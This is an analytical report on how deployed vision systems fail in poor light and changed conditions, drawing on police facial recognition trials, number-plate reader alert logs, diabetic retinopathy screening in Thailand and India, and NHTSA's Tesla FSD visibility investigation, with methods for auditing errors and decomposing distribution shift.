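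As daylight faded, the cameras raised their gain, the video became grainy and the software detected fewer faces. At the boxing match in October 2017, the police ran an old and a new version of the software on the same camera feeds. At one moment at dusk, the new version detected most of the faces in view while the old one detected none, so the images still contained enough information to find those faces. After dark, the new version failed too. Strong sunlight also caused trouble because it washed out some faces and made people squint.

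These findings come from observers at the events and don't include a miss rate for any condition. The police had hoped to get a baseline by putting officers' photographs on a separate watchlist, since they would know when those officers were near the cameras. At the football final, however, operators recorded no decision for 157 of the 367 alerts from this list. Record-keeping then became so unreliable that Davies and colleagues left these alerts out of their later results.

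They also ran a small seeded trial during a rugby match in March 2018. Seven volunteers made more than 90 passes at different speeds and angles, alone and as a group, with and without items such as hats, glasses and scarves. The system identified them on 76% of passes. Davies and colleagues also report 81%, which leaves out the passes where volunteers simply strolled straight towards the camera. The system missed more of these than expected, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Excluding them because the result was bad inflates the overall rate, so 76% is the fairer figure.

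Even that figure depends heavily on individual volunteers. The system missed one volunteer on half his passes, probably because he was blinking and trying not to laugh in his watchlist photograph. A cap pulled low and glasses that hid the eyes also caused problems. The system identified all seven volunteers when they walked together, although it analysed at most five faces per frame. However, a group of seven is a weak test of how it would handle a stadium crowd. The trial didn't test low light or bad weather.

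### Corsight's software on the 2022 footage

In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory ran a much larger trial of NEC's software for South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. Live recognition has to produce a decision within seconds of filming a person, even with many people in view (National Physical Laboratory, 2023). The recordings from the trial let testers try other software on the same people in the same streets. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes such a test of software from Corsight, which supplies Essex Police.

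The 401 participants were police cadets and people from acting agencies, aged 12 to 76. They walked past two cameras during five police deployments in London and Cardiff. Each wore a barcode badge, which staff scanned on each of about ten walks. The scans recorded 3,988 passes among an estimated 132,000 members of the public. The watchlist contained a photograph of each participant taken the same day and about 180,000 police custody photographs of other people.

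At a threshold of 55, which Essex Police uses, the software correctly identified participants on 89.3% of passes. When the laboratory ran the video without the participants' photographs on the watchlist, the software gave seven false alerts, an FPIR of 0.17%. For a more realistic watchlist of 18,000, this rate scales to about one false alert in 5,700 passes. The estimate is rough because all seven alerts came from three people. A threshold of 45 would have raised the TPIR to 93.8% and the FPIR on the full watchlist to 1.2%. A threshold of 63 would have produced no false alerts but lowered the TPIR to 83.1%.

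The TPIR also varied between deployments. In the table, passers-by per hour is the estimated crowd size divided by the length of the video.

| Deployment (2022) | Passers-by per hour | Participants | TPIR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Street, 7 July | 3,400 | 71 | 84.2% | 2.1 |
| Oxford Street, 14 July | 4,400 | 60 | 91.0% | 2.3 |
| Oxford Street, 16 July | 4,800 | 89 | 85.4% | 2.3 |
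| Piccadilly Circus, 28 July | 4,000 | 136 | 93.3% | 1.3 |
| Queen Street, Cardiff, 13 August | 1,600 | 45 | 91.2% | 2.2 |

The nine-point range between deployments is statistically significant (p = 0.001). It is slightly wider than the range between demographic groups, from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, which was not significant (p = 0.15). The laboratory didn't correct for multiple tests, but the result for deployments would survive a Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of about 0.006 for the nine tests reported at this threshold. The tests use one rate per person, which accounts for the repeated walks.

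The laboratory calls this variation environmental, but the data don't show what caused it. Crowd size alone doesn't explain it well, since the TPIR was lowest on the quietest of the London days and 91% on the second busiest. Location alone isn't enough either, because the rate on Oxford Street differed by seven points between 7 and 14 July. Short, dense surges in the crowd could still have had an effect that the hourly averages hide.

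The mix of participants differed too, with more Black participants on 28 July than on any other date. This probably explains only a small part of the variation, because over the whole trial the software identified Black participants on 90.8% of passes and white participants on 87.6%. At those rates, a date with 30 percentage points more Black participants and 30 points fewer white ones than another would have a TPIR about one point higher. Age, hats or sunglasses could also have added to the variation.

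Some of the difference between demographic groups may also come from the dates on which people took part. The laboratory considers the software equitable at this threshold partly because it found no significant difference among the six groups, but its test for any difference among them is less sensitive to a gap between two groups than a direct comparison would be. The gap between Black and white men was 7.8 points, and the published standard errors imply a 95% interval from about 3 to 13. This gap is probably an overestimate because these two groups differed the most, but it would narrowly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 15 possible pairs.

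The 89% was measured in favourable conditions. Every day of filming was bright and sunny, so the trial provides no evidence about dusk or street lighting. The organisers told participants not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera or bunch into one large group, both of which often hide faces. The participants' photographs were at most hours old, whereas wanted people may have changed since the police photographed them. The laboratory also ran Corsight's software on recorded video, so the trial didn't test whether a computer in a van could keep up with a live crowd, which the one in Cardiff failed to do.

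### Half the participants missed in Chelmsford

Essex Police also commissioned a seeded trial from the University of Cambridge and published the report, *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, in March 2026. The journalists Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past marked police vans in Chelmsford during a live deployment. At the usual threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

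Chance can't explain the difference from 89%. Even if each actor had counted only once, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. The difference is also far larger than the variation between the laboratory's five deployments, the worst of which had a rate of 84%. Something about the Chelmsford trial must have been very different, and there are several possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | What is known | Status |
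|---|---|---|
| A stricter threshold | Both rates are for a threshold of 55 | Ruled out |
| A longer watchlist | The laboratory had the higher rate with a list of about 180,000, while Essex Police averages 2,000 | Very unlikely |
| Live operation | The laboratory used recorded video, and the Cambridge trial used a working system | Real difference, effect unknown |
| Cameras and their position | The laboratory's video came from other forces' cameras in other streets | Real difference, effect unknown |
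| Light | The laboratory's video was from sunny days in July and August, and the Cambridge trial took place in February | Real difference in season, effect unknown |
| Hidden or averted faces | The laboratory's participants had instructions that kept faces visible | Possible |
| Reference photographs | The laboratory used good photographs from the same day | Possible |
| Software version and settings | These can change how large a face must be before the software analyses it | Possible |

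None of the last six is an established cause. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* notes that environmental conditions affected identification in both studies, so it is reasonable to suspect light or camera position. But this doesn't show that either caused a loss of nearly 40 points. In November 2025 the county's data ethics committee was still looking for an answer, and it advised the police to bring both teams together to find out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025).

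The studies' results on ethnicity are more alike than their conclusions suggest. The Cambridge researchers found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants than others. Superintendent Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, puts the gap in identification rates between Black and white participants at about 10 percentage points, compared with 3 in the laboratory's test. But the same difference in scores produces a larger gap when the overall rate is near 50%, because more scores lie close to the threshold. If the rates in Chelmsford were 55% and 45%, the odds of identification would be about 1.5 times as high for Black participants, compared with 1.4 times in the laboratory's test. The poor conditions in Chelmsford may therefore have widened a gap that was hard to detect in good conditions.

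False identifications were rare in Chelmsford, affecting only six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up about a quarter of the sample. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time.

### What Essex Police did next

Essex Police received the Cambridge results three months before the laboratory's. The force paused live facial recognition on 26 August 2025. It later publicly attributed the pause to the Cambridge study, but Jennings also links it to three false alerts between 18 and 26 August. One came from a very small photograph that the system should have rejected, and another from a side view of a missing child.

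The police then changed several settings. Watchlist photographs now have to show a face at least 100 pixels wide, and the software analyses a face in the live video only once it reaches 60 pixels instead of 50. The second change should make comparisons more accurate, but it could also cause misses, because the software never compares people who turn away before their faces reach that size. Corsight says it has also reduced the difference between ethnic groups. Both trials took place before these changes, so their results may not apply to the system now in use.

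The Cambridge researchers thought the police could safely lower the threshold. The police asked Paul Taylor, the national Police Chief Scientific Adviser, who advised against going below 50 or above 55. Taylor said a threshold of 51 was possible but might not be worthwhile, since it would add 1.7 percentage points to the identification rate and 0.23 points to the false alarm rate. The police kept the threshold at 55.

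Both of Taylor's figures come from the laboratory's test and may not apply to Essex. The increase in false alarms matches the results for a watchlist of 180,000. With the 2,000 photographs that Essex Police typically uses, the increase would be about 90 times smaller, or one extra false alarm in roughly 39,000 faces. The gain in identifications could be larger than 1.7 points, because the software missed few people in the laboratory's footage. Lowering the threshold would help if many of the people missed in Chelmsford scored just below 55, but not if the software never detected their faces.

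A small check by the police supports the first possibility. After a false alert in Southend in October 2024, they ran the video again at a lower threshold of 40. The original deployment had produced five alerts, one of them false. The second run produced the same five and four more, all of which appeared to show people on the watchlist, although the police couldn't be sure. If all four were correct, the lower threshold doubled the number of correct identifications from four to eight. In the laboratory's footage, the same change raised the number of correct identifications by only 7%.

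Essex Police resumed deployments of live face recognition in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that the system scanned 353,000 faces without a false match. This is good news for passers-by, but the figure doesn't show how many people on the watchlist the system missed.

### Designing a trial that separates the causes

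To find out why a system misses people, testers have to vary light, crowding and camera position separately while keeping the participants the same. For each pass, they should record:

- the light at face height, and the camera's exposure time and gain
- the number of people in view, and whether anyone hid the participant's face
- the camera's height, angle and distance, and the width of the face in pixels
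- who the participant was, what they wore on their head and face, and the age of their watchlist photograph
- whether the software detected the face, its best score for the right photograph, and any delay before the alert

Suppose a police force runs a trial on a shopping street in November, when it is dark by five o'clock. The street is quiet at 9:30, busy at 12:30 and 17:30, and quiet again at 20:30, so one day covers every combination of light and crowding. The testers recruit 240 people and divide them among four dates, with a similar mix of age, gender and ethnicity on each. Everyone walks past three times in each session, so the same people appear in every condition. On two of the dates, the trial starts in the evening and finishes the next day, so that participants aren't always more tired in the dark sessions.

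Two cameras film every pass, one at head height and the other three metres up. The testers score the cameras separately. The National Physical Laboratory combined the results from its two cameras, which suits a test of the whole system but can't show which position works better. The identification rates might look like this:

| Session | Low camera | High camera |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, quiet | 94% | 90% |
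| Bright, busy | 82% | 88% |
| Dark, quiet | 84% | 80% |
| Dark, busy | 56% | 74% |

If the testers had used only the low camera and compared a quiet morning with a busy evening, they would have seen a drop of 38 points, about the same as the contrast between the two British trials, without knowing the reason. The full table shows that darkness alone costs the low camera 10 points and crowding alone costs it 12. Together they cost 16 points more than the sum of the two:

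extra loss = (bright, busy) + (dark, quiet) − (bright, quiet) − (dark, busy) = 82 + 84 − 94 − 56 = 16

For the high camera, the loss from crowding in daylight is only 2 points, and the extra loss is 4. Raising the camera would therefore help a great deal in dark crowds but lose about 4 points when the street is quiet.

With 240 participants, the margin of error would be roughly 4 points for a comparison between two sessions and 6 points for the extra loss. Chance could explain the high camera's extra loss but not the low camera's. If each person had taken part in only one kind of session and walked past 12 times, the margin for comparing sessions would be about 7 points, because differences between people would add to the uncertainty. Four dates are too few to represent all weather, so the testers should report each date separately and not claim to have tested fog or snow.

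The testers should run the system live and then again on the recordings. If it identifies a participant on the recording but not in the street, the computer was probably too slow. They can also repeat the test on the recordings using older watchlist photographs of the same people, to measure how much a recent photograph helps. Testing on recordings requires permission to keep the video, which Essex Police normally deletes within 31 days.

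The trial would be too small to compare false alerts between conditions. Even with a watchlist of 180,000, its 2,880 passes would produce only about five false alerts at the rate the National Physical Laboratory found.

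## Alert records and incident reports from systems in use

A field trial with known participants lasts a few days, whereas a system in use leaves records for as long as it runs. Most of these are alert logs or incident reports. An alert log lists everything the system reported, so an auditor can calculate precision once someone has checked each alert. The auditor can't calculate recall from the log, because it doesn't include misses. An incident report describes a failure that somebody noticed, such as a crash, and rarely includes how often the system worked in the same conditions.

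### False alerts about stolen cars in Roseville

An automated number-plate reader photographs passing cars, reads their plates with machine learning and compares them with a list of wanted cars. The police department in Roseville, California, uses readers made by Flock Safety. It reports that of 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies, 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. The alerts date from 2023 and 2024, according to the news site Davis Vanguard, which relays a Business Insider investigation.

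The police could count the misreads because staff have to check every alert. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the wanted plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. An officer must then read the plate on the car itself before stopping anyone. None of the misreads led to a stop or an arrest.

The 71% is the share of these alerts that were wrong, not the share of all plates that were misread. Most plates match nothing on the list and produce no alert, whether the camera reads them correctly or not.

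An invented example shows how different the two rates can be. Suppose the cameras photograph a million plates, including those of 20 wanted cars, and misread 4% of all plates both by day and by night. Suppose also that one misread in 1,000 matches a plate on the wanted list.

| | Night | Day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plates photographed | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wanted cars | 8 | 12 | 20 |
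| Misread plates | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| False alerts | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| True alerts | 7.7 | 11.5 | 19.2 |
| Share of alerts that are false | 34% | 76% | 68% |

The cameras read 96% of plates correctly, yet they produce about 40 false alerts and 19 true ones, because so few of the passing cars are wanted. In general,

false alerts / true alerts = m × q / [w × (1 − m)]

where m is the misread rate, q the chance that a misread matches the list and w the share of passing cars that are wanted. In Roseville the ratio was 1,011 to 416, or 2.4. With q and w as in the example, that would mean a misread rate of 4.6%. If wanted cars were five times as common, it would mean about 20%. The alert log fits both rates equally well.

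The table also shows why an auditor shouldn't compare conditions by the share of alerts that are false. The cameras misread the same share of plates by day and at night, but a much smaller share of alerts is false at night (34%) because a larger proportion of the cars on the road are wanted. False alerts per plate photographed are a fairer measure (4 per 100,000 both by day and at night), provided that the wanted list stays the same. Calculating this rate requires a count of all the plates read in each condition, including those that produced no alert.

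Flock disputes that Roseville's results are typical and says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly under optimal conditions. But at 96% per character, a camera would read all seven characters of a standard Californian plate correctly 75% of the time if errors were independent (0.96⁷). The share of plates read correctly would probably be higher, because errors tend to occur together on blurred plates.

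The company also blames the way Roseville used the cameras. To avoid photographing drivers' faces, the city captured only the rear of each car. Flock says the hardware was old and the cameras were higher and farther from the cars than it recommends. Distance is a plausible cause, since it leaves fewer pixels for each character. The police could test this by comparing misread rates between near and distant cameras, but their published figures don't break down misreads by camera, time of day or light.

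Flock says performance has improved since 2024. The police haven't confirmed this, because their data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. In April 2025 a supervisor told Flock that 16 of the previous week's 17 alerts were wrong. The supervisor may have reported that week because it was very bad, so the figure is weak evidence of the average error rate.

Some false alerts also involve the same car repeatedly. The cameras flagged one man's car at least six times because they confused an 8 with a 9, and kept doing so after he removed a plate cover. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right* adds that officers have learned to ignore alerts for this plate. The wanted car would trigger an alert with the same number, so officers could tell the two cars apart only by looking at the photograph. As with repeated video frames, an auditor shouldn't count these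 repeated alerts as independent errors.

Police records also describe cars that the cameras failed to identify, including some connected with mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli. Officers noticed these misses because they were already looking for the cars, and nobody knows how many other wanted cars passed without an alert.

Misses are easy to estimate for number-plate readers. The software reads a plate before comparing it with the list, so it should misread wanted cars about as often as other cars, unless thieves have altered or covered their plates. An auditor can draw ordinary photographs at random, have someone type out the plates and count how often the software's reading differs. Under the assumptions used earlier for sample sizes, about 550 plates by day and 550 at night would give an 80% chance of detecting a misread rate that doubles from 4% to 8%. This check leaves out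 cars the camera never photographed. It also has no equivalent in face recognition, where the auditor doesn't know who the passers-by are.

### Missing outcomes in Los Angeles

A log of alerts is of little use if it doesn't record what happened next. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) tried to trace the results of license plate alerts in August and September 2025. Cameras in police cars had produced 50,183 alerts for only 5,911 different plates, an average of 8.5 per plate, partly because several police cars often drove to the same scene and each photographed the same wanted car.

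Officers could choose one outcome from a menu. If they chose nothing, the software recorded "no action taken". It recorded this outcome for 4,575 plates, and the record doesn't distinguish an officer who confirmed the match and drove on from one who never used the menu. For another 1,182 alerts, the recorded action didn't match what had happened, often because several officers had entered different outcomes for one incident. Cameras on the roofs of police cars recorded no outcomes.

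The police department's cameras read about 210.6 million plates in those two months. That count includes roof, pole and trailer cameras as well as the cameras inside cars, but the 50,183 alerts came only from the cameras inside cars. An auditor needs both counts from the same cameras to calculate the alert rate.

In 161 cases, the camera read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. Delays in updating the list can cause this, for example when the owner has already recovered the car. The driver faces the same risk of a mistaken stop as after a misread, but better lighting or a better camera would not help. An audit of the vision system therefore has to separate misreads from outdated list entries. If the log recorded only that an alert was "wrong", the outdated entries could hide a difference in misread rates between day and night.

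### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

A system that can withhold a result leaves a record of some of the cases it handles poorly. Google developed one that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand by observing and interviewing nurses. Their visits took place over eight months, according to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

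Google's diabetic retinopathy screening system was over 90% accurate in earlier tests, but it rejected photographs below a set level of quality. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reported that it rejected more than a fifth of photographs in the clinics. Nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor lighting. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate, presumably because it varied between clinics.

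Retinal cameras used without eye drops need a dark room so that the patient's pupils widen. In bright rooms the pupils stay narrow and let less light reach the retina, which can leave dark areas in the photograph. For this reason, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, sealed the windows of examination rooms in India and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes before taking photographs.

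Patients whose photographs the Thai system rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses spent time retaking photographs, and some believed the rejected ones showed healthy eyes. The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs, together with the patient's records, before deciding on a referral. An auditor can also use such reviews to check whether the photographs lacked the necessary information or the system's quality limit was too strict. The study didn't vary the lighting, so it can't show how many rejections the lighting caused.

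Later results show that frequent rejections don't necessarily mean poor diagnoses. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system found 91.4% of the sight-threatening cases, while regional retina specialists reading the same photographs found 84.8%. Both were right about roughly 95% of the patients without such disease.

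Google's diabetic retinopathy system has also screened more than 600,000 patients in southern India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) evaluates it on photographs drawn at random about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, each graded by three ophthalmologists. The sample included patients the system had declared healthy, so it could reveal cases the system had missed.

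The system rejected 20.9% of the 4,537 photographs, and the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. At least 351 of the system's 947 rejections were therefore photographs that the ophthalmologists could read. Google had set a strict quality limit to make the remaining diagnoses more accurate, and hospitals could in principle choose a looser one.

The system recognised 97.0% of severe cases among the photographs good enough to grade. It classed the other four as moderate, which still led to a referral, so none of the 146 patients with severe disease went without one. By the Rule of 3, the true rate of missed referrals could still be as high as about 2%. The sample also left out photographs on which the three ophthalmologists couldn't agree, and these may have been harder than average.

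The system rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. Brant and colleagues could make this comparison because the records included age. The records also included sex, camera model and clinic, but not the light in the room or the width of the pupil. The researchers suspect that cloudy lenses and narrow pupils explain the difference, but they couldn't measure how much each contributed.

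A low rejection rate can also be a bad sign. Duggal and colleagues tested a different company's system in a darkened room at an Indian health centre, where it accepted photographs of 682 of 686 eyes. Human graders could not grade 50 of the 686, but the system had accepted 46 of those, including all 21 eyes with cataracts. An auditor who saw only the rejection log would have concluded that nearly all the photographs were good.

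### Tesla crashes in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, using only cameras to see the road. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating it in October 2024, after four crashes in which a car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of such conditions but doesn't mention darkness, so the case provides little evidence about ordinary driving at night.

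On March 18, 2026, the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that this stage typically comes before a recall. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million at the start, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

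NHTSA had identified nine crashes by the time of its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The document focuses on a part of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system that should detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, this part gave no warning or gave one only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

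Tesla began work on an update to this warning system in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026 the regulator still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon-counting", its new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the loss of vision in glare.

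Nine crashes with the same kind of failure are good evidence that the failure exists. They don't show how much glare or fog raises the risk, because that depends on how far the cars drove in those conditions:

crash rate in a condition = crashes in that condition / miles driven in it with the system on

Suppose cars using such a system had 9 crashes in poor visibility and 90 in clear conditions. If 2% of their miles were in poor visibility, the crash rate there would be 4.9 times the rate in clear conditions. If the share were 20%, it would be 0.4 times the rate in clear conditions. The number of cars on the road can't replace the mileage, since some owners rarely use the system and others live where fog is common. To compare day with night, the regulator would need the miles driven at night with FSD on.

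The count of nine crashes is also uncertain. Even if every crash was reported, chance alone gives it a 95% interval of about 4 to 17. Tesla told the regulator that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes some may have gone unreported. The count also leaves out failures where the driver took over in time to prevent a crash. Measuring takeovers per mile in each condition would reveal more of the system's failures, although cautious drivers also take over when nothing is wrong.

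A car's own software is a poor source for the condition label in this case. If the car logs "poor visibility" only when FSD detects it, the worst failures will count as crashes in clear weather. Investigators can label the conditions without relying on what FSD detected by checking weather records for fog and calculating the sun's position relative to the car from the time, place and direction of travel.

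### Records an operator should keep

Operators could easily have avoided most of the gaps in these cases by deciding what to record before their systems went into use. The table gives a possible entry for a number-plate camera.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, time and software version | Camera 7, 18:42, version 3.1 | A faulty update can look like the effect of winter evenings |
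| Exposure time, gain and light level | 1/250 second, high gain, 5 lux | "Night" includes both lit and unlit streets |
| Reading, confidence score and threshold | 7ABC128, 0.81, 0.75 | Nobody can work out the effect of a different threshold |
| Reason for checking | Random sample | Errors that people happened to notice distort the error rate |
| Correct reading | 7ABC129 | The auditor can't count misreads |
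| Status of the list entry | Still wanted | Outdated entries count as camera errors |
| Action taken | Not reviewed | A blank looks like a decision to do nothing |
| Incident number | 2051 | One car with eight alerts counts as eight cars |

Operators also need running totals of everything the system processed, broken down by camera and hour, so that auditors can turn error counts into rates. For a car, the equivalent is the distance driven with the system on, broken down by light and weather. A system that can reject an image should log each rejection and its reason. When people learn of a miss other than through the random sample, as the Roseville officers did, they should record it separately.

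The random sample has to include inputs that produced no alert. Random sampling works well for plates and retinal photographs, where someone can check the answer for every input, but less well for rare events. In the example with 20 wanted cars in a million, a random sample of 1,000 photographs would include a wanted car only about 2% of the time. A street camera may likewise record thousands of empty frames for every person it misses, so the operator should sample more heavily from hours when people are likely to be present and weight the results to correct for this.

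Keeping more records can conflict with privacy. Roseville deletes plate data after 60 days, while Los Angeles stores it for five years. To study errors without keeping images for years, staff can label a random sample each week, then delete the photographs and plate numbers and keep only the conditions, the confidence score and whether the reading was right. An auditor could then compare one winter with the next. Labelling mistakes can't be corrected once the photographs are deleted, so a second person should check some of the labels before then.

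## Predicting and tracking errors when conditions change

An operator who measures a street camera's errors in June may want to predict its errors in December. The camera will take more of its pictures in the dark then, and rain or new street lamps may change how night pictures look. Researchers call such a difference between test inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift.

### Two parts of a rise in error

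The overall error rate can rise because a difficult condition becomes more common, or because the classifier does worse within a condition. Let pₛ be a subgroup's share of the test images and eₛ its error rate there, and let qₛ and fₛ be the same two figures in use. If every image belongs to exactly one subgroup,

rise in error = Σ (qₛ − pₛ) × eₛ + Σ qₛ × (fₛ − eₛ)

The first sum is the effect of the new mix of conditions, and the second is the effect of changes in the error rate within each condition. For example, the classifier from the first section erred on 3% of day images and 40% of night images in testing, where 5% of the images were taken at night. In use, half of the images are taken at night, and the error rate on them has risen to 50%.

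| | Night images | Error at night | Error by day | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In testing | 5% | 40% | 3% | 4.85% |
| New mix, old error rates | 50% | 40% | 3% | 21.5% |
| In use | 50% | 50% | 3% | 26.5% |

The new mix adds 16.65 percentage points and the worse performance at night adds 5.

These figures depend on the order of the steps. If the error rate at night rises first, while night images are still rare, it adds only 0.5 points, and the new mix then adds 21.15. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses Shapley values to divide a change in performance among factors, averaging each factor's contribution over all possible orders. That would give 18.9 points for the mix and 2.75 for the worse performance at night. The order in the table is useful because an auditor can forecast its first step before winter. The auditor should also report that the error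 rate at night rose by 10 points, since that figure doesn't depend on the order.

Economists have long used a similar split, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to explain disparities between groups. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) notes that many machine-learning versions give no confidence intervals, which matters when labels are few. If the 50% came from only 40 night images, its 95% interval would run from about 35% to 65%. Even if the old rate were known exactly, the second part could then range from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 12.5 points.

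The formula also needs a test error rate for every condition, and some conditions in use may never have occurred in testing. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates only on inputs that are common in both collections. They find these by training a second classifier to tell test inputs from inputs in use. The inputs it can't place with confidence count as shared. The rise in error then has three parts, each with its own remedy:

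- If familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, developers can retrain the classifier with more weight on them.
- If the classifier does worse on familiar inputs, they may need new labels or another source of information, such as a second sensor.
- If the errors are on inputs that were rare or absent before, such as snow, they need to collect examples of those.

In the night example, 88% of the shared distribution would be daytime, so the method would attribute only 1.2 points to worse performance at night. This is another reason to report the 10-point rise directly.

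### Predicting the effect of a new mix

To predict the first part, an auditor reweights the error rates from testing by the shares expected in use:

predicted error = Σ qₛ × eₛ

For the street camera, this is 3% plus 37% times the share of night images. The result is 10.4% when a fifth of the images are taken at night and 21.5% when half are. With 500 night images in the test set, the 21.5% figure has a margin of error of about 2 points.

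The auditor needs no new labels of people for this, only an estimate of how common night images have become. If a program sorts the images, its mistakes will distort that share. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, a study of vision-language models, use a standard correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If half the images in a collection were taken at night, a program that recognises 85% of night images and wrongly flags 5% of day images would flag 45% of the collection. The formula corrects that 45% to 50%, the true share of night images.

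*Mandoline* (2021) extends reweighting to several overlapping conditions. The user names the conditions, and the method weights the labelled test images so that these conditions are as common as they are in the unlabelled images from deployment. The bias of its estimate depends on how well the named conditions capture the shift.

Reweighting fails when an important condition has no label. Suppose the camera's 40% error rate at night is an average over two kinds of scene. Quiet streets make up 80% of the night images in the test set and have an error rate of 30%, while crowds make up 20% and have an error rate of 80%. In December, people shop after dark and crowds make up 40% of the night images. The error rate at night rises to 50% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 80%), although the classifier is no worse in either kind of scene.

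An auditor who has labelled only day and night will predict an error rate of 21.5% but measure 26.5%. The decomposition will attribute the 5-point difference to worse performance at night, so the operator may look for a dirty lens or a faulty software update. If the auditor had also labelled crowding, reweighting would have predicted 26.5% exactly. A rise in the error rate within one condition can therefore be caused by a change in the mix of another condition that nobody recorded.

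### What wildlife cameras show

Real changes usually alter more than one condition. The real night photographs used to check AegisBench, for example, also showed different places from its training images. Much of the evidence on natural shifts comes from camera traps, which ecologists leave in the wild to photograph passing animals. Like street cameras, they stay in one place and record whatever appears, day and night.

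*WILDS* (2020), an early collection of shifts that arose in practice, includes a dataset that tests whether a classifier trained on images from some camera traps can recognise animals in images from others. The cameras differ in illumination, colour, angle, background and vegetation, and in how often each species appears. Earlier work had found that classifiers learn to associate a species with the scenery and lighting at particular cameras. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) cites a classifier, trained on American images, whose accuracy fell to 81.8% on Canadian images of the same species.

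A random split of the images hides this problem because it puts pictures from the same camera in both the training and test sets. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) concludes that a model needs testing at sites absent from its training before anyone relies on it. A street-camera supplier should keep whole streets out of the training data and test the model on those streets.

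Larger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a model that can name over 800,000 species, on pictures from 546 camera traps. Without any training on the individual sites, the model's accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. These figures average the accuracy for each species, so common animals don't dominate them. The model also had a list of the species expected at each camera, which made the task easier.

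Conditions also change over time for a camera that stays in place. Jeon and colleagues divided each camera's pictures into periods of about a month and found large changes in scenery and species from one period to the next. An operator can measure a change in the mix of conditions by adding up the absolute changes in each condition's share. The result is 0 if no share changes and 2 if all the old conditions disappear. The street camera's change from 5% to 50% night images gives a result of 0.9.

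### Whether the better classifier stays better

A buyer who can't test classifiers under the new conditions may hope that the one that did best under the old conditions will still be the best. Early evidence supported this hope. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong correlation between accuracy before and after a shift across a wide range of models. The correlation held for everyday photographs, satellite images and wildlife camera images, but was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. Such a correlation helps a buyer choose between classifiers, but all of them could still lose 20 percentage points of accuracy while keeping the same ranking.

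The pattern can also reverse, so that higher accuracy before a shift goes with lower accuracy after it. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes this in experiments on satellite images, where some training labels were wrong and the data contained a spurious correlation. Networks that fitted the wrong labels exactly no longer followed the usual pattern, but it remained when the researchers stopped training early or used clean labels.

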